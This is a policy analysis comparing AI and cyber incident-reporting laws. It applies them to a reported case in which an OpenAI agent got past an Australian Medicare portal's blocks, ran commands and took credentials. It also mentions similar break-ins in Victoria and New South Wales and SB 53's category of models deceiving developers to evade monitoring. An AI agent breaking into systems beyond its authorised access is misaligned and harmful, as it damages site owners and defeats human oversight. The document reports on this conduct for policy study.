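Lawmakers who doubt that companies will volunteer information about incidents can require them to report it. The US Congress did this for critical infrastructure in 2022, when it passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) after the SolarWinds espionage campaign and the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the East Coast. The government had previously relied on voluntary cooperation, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA heard about the Colonial attack from the FBI, not from the company.

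CIRCIA, like most cyber reporting laws, requires the organisation that suffers the incident to report it. Newer laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union put that duty on the developer of the AI model. The difference matters most when a developer's own agent breaks into a system, because the victim may not have noticed the break-in.

### The rules compared

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Are defenders told? |
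|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident", usually involving death, injury or catastrophe | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risk, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public records requests | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Close to California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The office issues a yearly report | Not required |
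| CIRCIA (final rule pending) | Critical infrastructure organisations that suffer an incident | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours after reasonably believing it occurred; 24 hours after paying | CISA | Exempt from freedom of information requests and barred as evidence in court | Yes: CISA must pass on anonymised indicators of continuing threats |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under the code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must keep it confidential | Not required |
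| EU NIS2 directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors | An incident with a significant impact on their services | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | National response team or regulator | Officials must protect it when they pass it on | Affected customers, where appropriate |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (reporting since 11 September 2026) | Makers of software and connected devices | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report later | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cyber agency | The response team can delay passing it on for security reasons | Yes: the maker must tell affected users |

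California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

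A catastrophic risk means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. A developer whose model is stolen therefore does not have to report the theft to California until somebody is hurt, although a warning would be most useful to the government and other developers in the days after the theft. Finding that a model is dangerously good at hacking does not count as an incident, but large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

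The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in 2025, required reporting of a wider range of incidents. These included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law. Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It also takes effect in January 2027, and it requires large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028.

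CIRCIA's reporting deadlines are not yet in force because they depend on a rule that CISA must write. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, estimating that it would cover more than 300,000 organisations, but missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it. The final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

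The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

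### The Medicare portal under each law

None of these laws clearly required anyone to tell the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had been inside its Medicare portal. A reporting deadline for the developer would have started no later than 12 August, by which time OpenAI had documented the incident. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, and a deadline for the victim would have started around 15 September, when Services Australia confirmed the flaw.

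| Law | Did it require notice? | Latest date if the incident had counted | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | 27 August | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, not yet in force | 15 August | New York's Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice | Arguable, probably not | 17 August | EU AI Office |
| NIS2 | No, but a European victim might have had to report | 16 September, for the first warning | The victim's national response team |
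| CIRCIA | No, not yet in force | 18 September | CISA |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No | 24 hours after the software's maker learned of the exploit | National response team and ENISA |

The agent's conduct resembled part of California's definition of catastrophic risk, which can include risk from a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But the agent broke into a website of health-spending totals, and the break-in killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. The incident does not seem to fit the deception category either, because the agent got past the portal's blocks but no public account describes it deceiving OpenAI.

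Even if the incident had been reportable under SB 53, the report would have gone to a state office in California. The state can share such reports with its legislature and governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but foreign governments are not on the list, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). An American official could have alerted the Australian government, but SB 53 would not have required it.

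The European code fits this incident most closely, because an agent that runs commands on a government server and takes credentials may well have caused a serious cybersecurity breach. But the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and this model was an internal experiment. The Act's definition of a serious incident also covers fewer events than the code's list of deadlines, and a break-in that exposed no patient records does not obviously meet it. A cautious developer might still have reported by 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. However, the report would have gone to the EU's AI Office, which has no duty to warn an Australian victim.

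Laws that require the victim to report would have achieved little, because the reporting period begins only when the victim learns of the incident. If NIS2 had applied in Australia, and the incident had been serious enough, Services Australia would have had to give a first warning by 16 September. It told the Australian Signals Directorate on 15 September without any such deadline. CIRCIA would not have required OpenAI to report the incident, because it covers only what happens to a company's own systems, and the damage was to someone else's.

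The reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act began the day after OpenAI's email. They apply to companies that sell products in the EU, so they might have covered the maker of the portal's software. But the Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a "malicious actor" has used without the owner's permission. The agent was looking for a statistic on skin medicines, so it is hard to describe as malicious, and OpenAI did not send it to break in. Congress's 2015 definition of a threat, which does not mention malice, fits this kind of incident better.

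Australia already had reporting rules, but they mostly apply to organisations that suffer a breach, particularly of personal data. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes a proposal to make third parties quickly disclose breaches involving government identifiers. Services Australia's count of notifiable breaches attributed to malicious or criminal acts rose from seven in 2022–23 to 82 in 2024–25. The proposed power would also apply to organisations hit by a breach, so it would not have covered OpenAI.

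### What Australia has proposed

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review. Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) and agentic cyber incidents. It does not specify a deadline or a recipient. Headlines such as The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) slightly overstated this recommendation.

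The Australian government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), which draws on the official release and press reports. Ministers are considering six duties for AI companies, including rapid notification of incidents, security controls throughout development, independent evaluation of models and published safety frameworks. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also reports.

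The government at first released only the recommendations, but has since published the review itself. PM&C found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also faulted the government, whose procedures were well designed for malicious hacking but not for recognising a new kind of incident. Agencies were unsure whether this incident was new, so they did not consider its wider implications early, a problem that a reporting deadline for OpenAI would not have fixed.

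The law's usefulness will depend on what triggers a report. If only unauthorised access had to be reported, OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that neither the Victorian nor the New South Wales case was reportable. In Victoria, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics, and OpenAI maintains that it is unclear how much of that information was meant to be accessible, Gibson reports. In New South Wales, the crime-mapping site itself supplied the credentials that the model used. A trigger based on misaligned behaviour would be more likely to include both cases, because it depends on what the developer wanted the agent to do, which the developer knows, rather than on how well the website was secured.

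Two of the recommendations could have opposite effects on incident reporting. Recommendation 4 is to explore protections for companies that disclose incidents and near-misses, modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules. Those rules restrict how officials may use information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident, including against the company. Recommendation 8 is to explore new criminal penalties, including an offence for a developer whose model does harm if the developer "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". A developer's incident report could be the first evidence of that offence.

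The Australian government can reconcile mandatory reporting with criminal penalties if it writes protection for those who report into the same bill as the offence. For example, it could bar prosecutors from using the report while letting them establish the facts from other evidence. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare incident, according to the Guardian's reporting in Bot Mutiny, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the incident would have broken the planned laws.

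### The case for requiring reports

The argument for mandatory incident reporting rests on three claims, each partly true: companies leave out bad news when sharing is voluntary, deadlines make them report sooner, and an authority that receives a report can warn others.

#### Bad news

The FBI secretly gained access to the systems of the Hive ransomware gang in 2022 and could see whom the gang had attacked. Only about 20 per cent of the victims had contacted law enforcement, the bureau's director, Christopher Wray, said in January 2023. This is strong evidence that victims of crime stay quiet, though it comes from a single gang. AI developers may behave differently, since OpenAI eventually emailed Services Australia though no law required it to. But nobody has an independent list of AI incidents to compare with what developers have disclosed.

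A mandate can only require a company to report incidents it has found. If the duty begins at discovery, a search of old test runs as thorough as OpenAI's will oblige a developer to file many reports that it could have avoided by never searching. A badly designed law could thus give companies a reason not to look. Lawmakers can reduce this danger by also requiring developers to monitor their agents. Illinois's audits may help, as may the protections in California's SB 53 for employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general or a federal authority. California also lets members of the public file incident reports, so an outside researcher who sees an agent attacking websites does not have to wait for its developer to report it.

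Companies that fear a penalty for silence may report too much. After the EU's data protection rules introduced a 72-hour deadline in 2018, Britain's privacy regulator received about 500 calls a week on its breach line, and roughly a third concerned breaches that did not need to be reported. American stock market rules also led to over-reporting. From December 2023, listed companies had to disclose material cyber incidents within four business days of deciding that they were material. Many companies used the new heading for incidents they had not found to be material, so in May 2024 a senior official at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked them to report those incidents under a different one.

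The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions will produce so many reports that serious ones are missed, and that vague definitions will lead each company to report different things. The British and American experience supports the first warning. California's definition, however, is so narrow that it omits the theft of a model if nobody has yet been hurt, and it would have omitted the Medicare incident. A regulator that supervises a dozen large developers can read more reports from each than one that supervises 300,000 organisations, so lawmakers can require reports on a wider range of incidents from developers than from hospitals.

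#### Deadlines and duplicate forms

Under a 72-hour deadline running from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare portal incident by 15 August, 26 days before it sent its email. The Forum objects that an early report will be unreliable if the law implicitly expects a company to have finished its analysis. That is a fair criticism of a law that demands a full account in three days, but OpenAI's September email was still wrong about the credentials, even with the extra time.

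Reporting in stages deals with most of the problem. Under NIS2, an organisation first sends a short warning, then an assessment, and explains the cause a month later. SB 53 also lets a developer amend its report. But its 15-day deadline is much too long for defenders, since attackers exploited the LiteLLM flaw within 36 hours of its publication. The deadline is reasonable for oversight, which is probably what California had in mind.

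Every additional law also brings its own form and deadline. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal cyber reporting requirements in force, run by 22 agencies. A single incident at a utility can still require reports to several of them, each with a different definition and deadline, according to *CIRCIA Harmonization*, an account of a GAO panel by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber. geomastery's *A harder target* reports that an Australian government review conceded that compliance reporting takes scarce security staff away from responding to incidents. At a waterworks with only one IT employee, that person could be filling out forms while the attacker is still in the system.

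Officials know about the duplication. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA's final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). CIRCIA lets an organisation skip a second report if it has already given substantially similar information to another agency that has an agreement with CISA. SB 53 allows California to accept a report made under a comparable federal rule. Duplicate forms are a smaller problem for frontier developers, which can afford staff to fill them in, so they are a weak argument against a reporting duty that applies only to developers.

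#### Getting from the authority to defenders

Of these laws, CIRCIA does the most to turn reports into warnings for others. It directs CISA to review reports of continuing threats immediately and send anonymized indicators to those who need them. In November, CISA released a more detailed reporting form, which it expects will help it connect incidents that would otherwise look separate. But the kinds of incident that Mascellino lists from the form are malware, social engineering, hacking and insider threats, and none of these categories would reveal that ten break-ins involved the same AI model. CISA's staff losses will also limit how many reports it can turn into warnings.

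California's arrangements are much weaker. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but is not required to pass them on. Its only regular publication is an annual report to the legislature and governor containing "anonymized and aggregated information" (Mayer Brown, 2025), which is useful to lawmakers but would not help a hospital under attack. The office houses the state's cybersecurity centre, whose staff could write alerts, and a one-sentence amendment to SB 53 could require them to do so.

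None of these laws requires a developer to notify the victim when its agent breaks into an organisation's systems, although the voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 asks for this. Data breach laws suggest that direct notice can work. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in 2011 that American state laws requiring companies to notify people whose data they had lost reduced identity theft from such breaches by about 6 per cent. The benefit was modest, but people who get a breach letter can do little beyond watching their bank accounts, whereas Services Australia could have fixed the vulnerability. A duty to tell the victim within 72 hours, with a copy to the national cyber agency, would be a simpler remedy. It would also work across borders, because the developer would not have to wait for a regulator in one country to contact a regulator in another.

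#### Candour

A mandate could also make companies more guarded in voluntary groups, as the Forum fears. European law offers a partial answer in NIS2, under which organisations may voluntarily report near-misses without incurring new obligations by doing so.

Aviation uses both mandatory and voluntary reporting. American airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. The board investigates but does not regulate. Pilots voluntarily report lesser mistakes to NASA. The Forum prefers a similar division.

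In 2001, Denmark required air traffic controllers to report near-misses, protected those who did so from punishment, and made it an offence for recipients to reveal the reports. The number of reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The duty and the protection began together, so their effects can't be separated, but the increase shows that people can be candid under a mandate. An AI company has more reasons to stay silent than a controller does, because it must also consider competitors, shareholders and customers' lawyers. A developer would therefore need protection from more than its regulator before it reported every failed break-in, such as the attempts on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, as readily as Danish controllers report near-misses.
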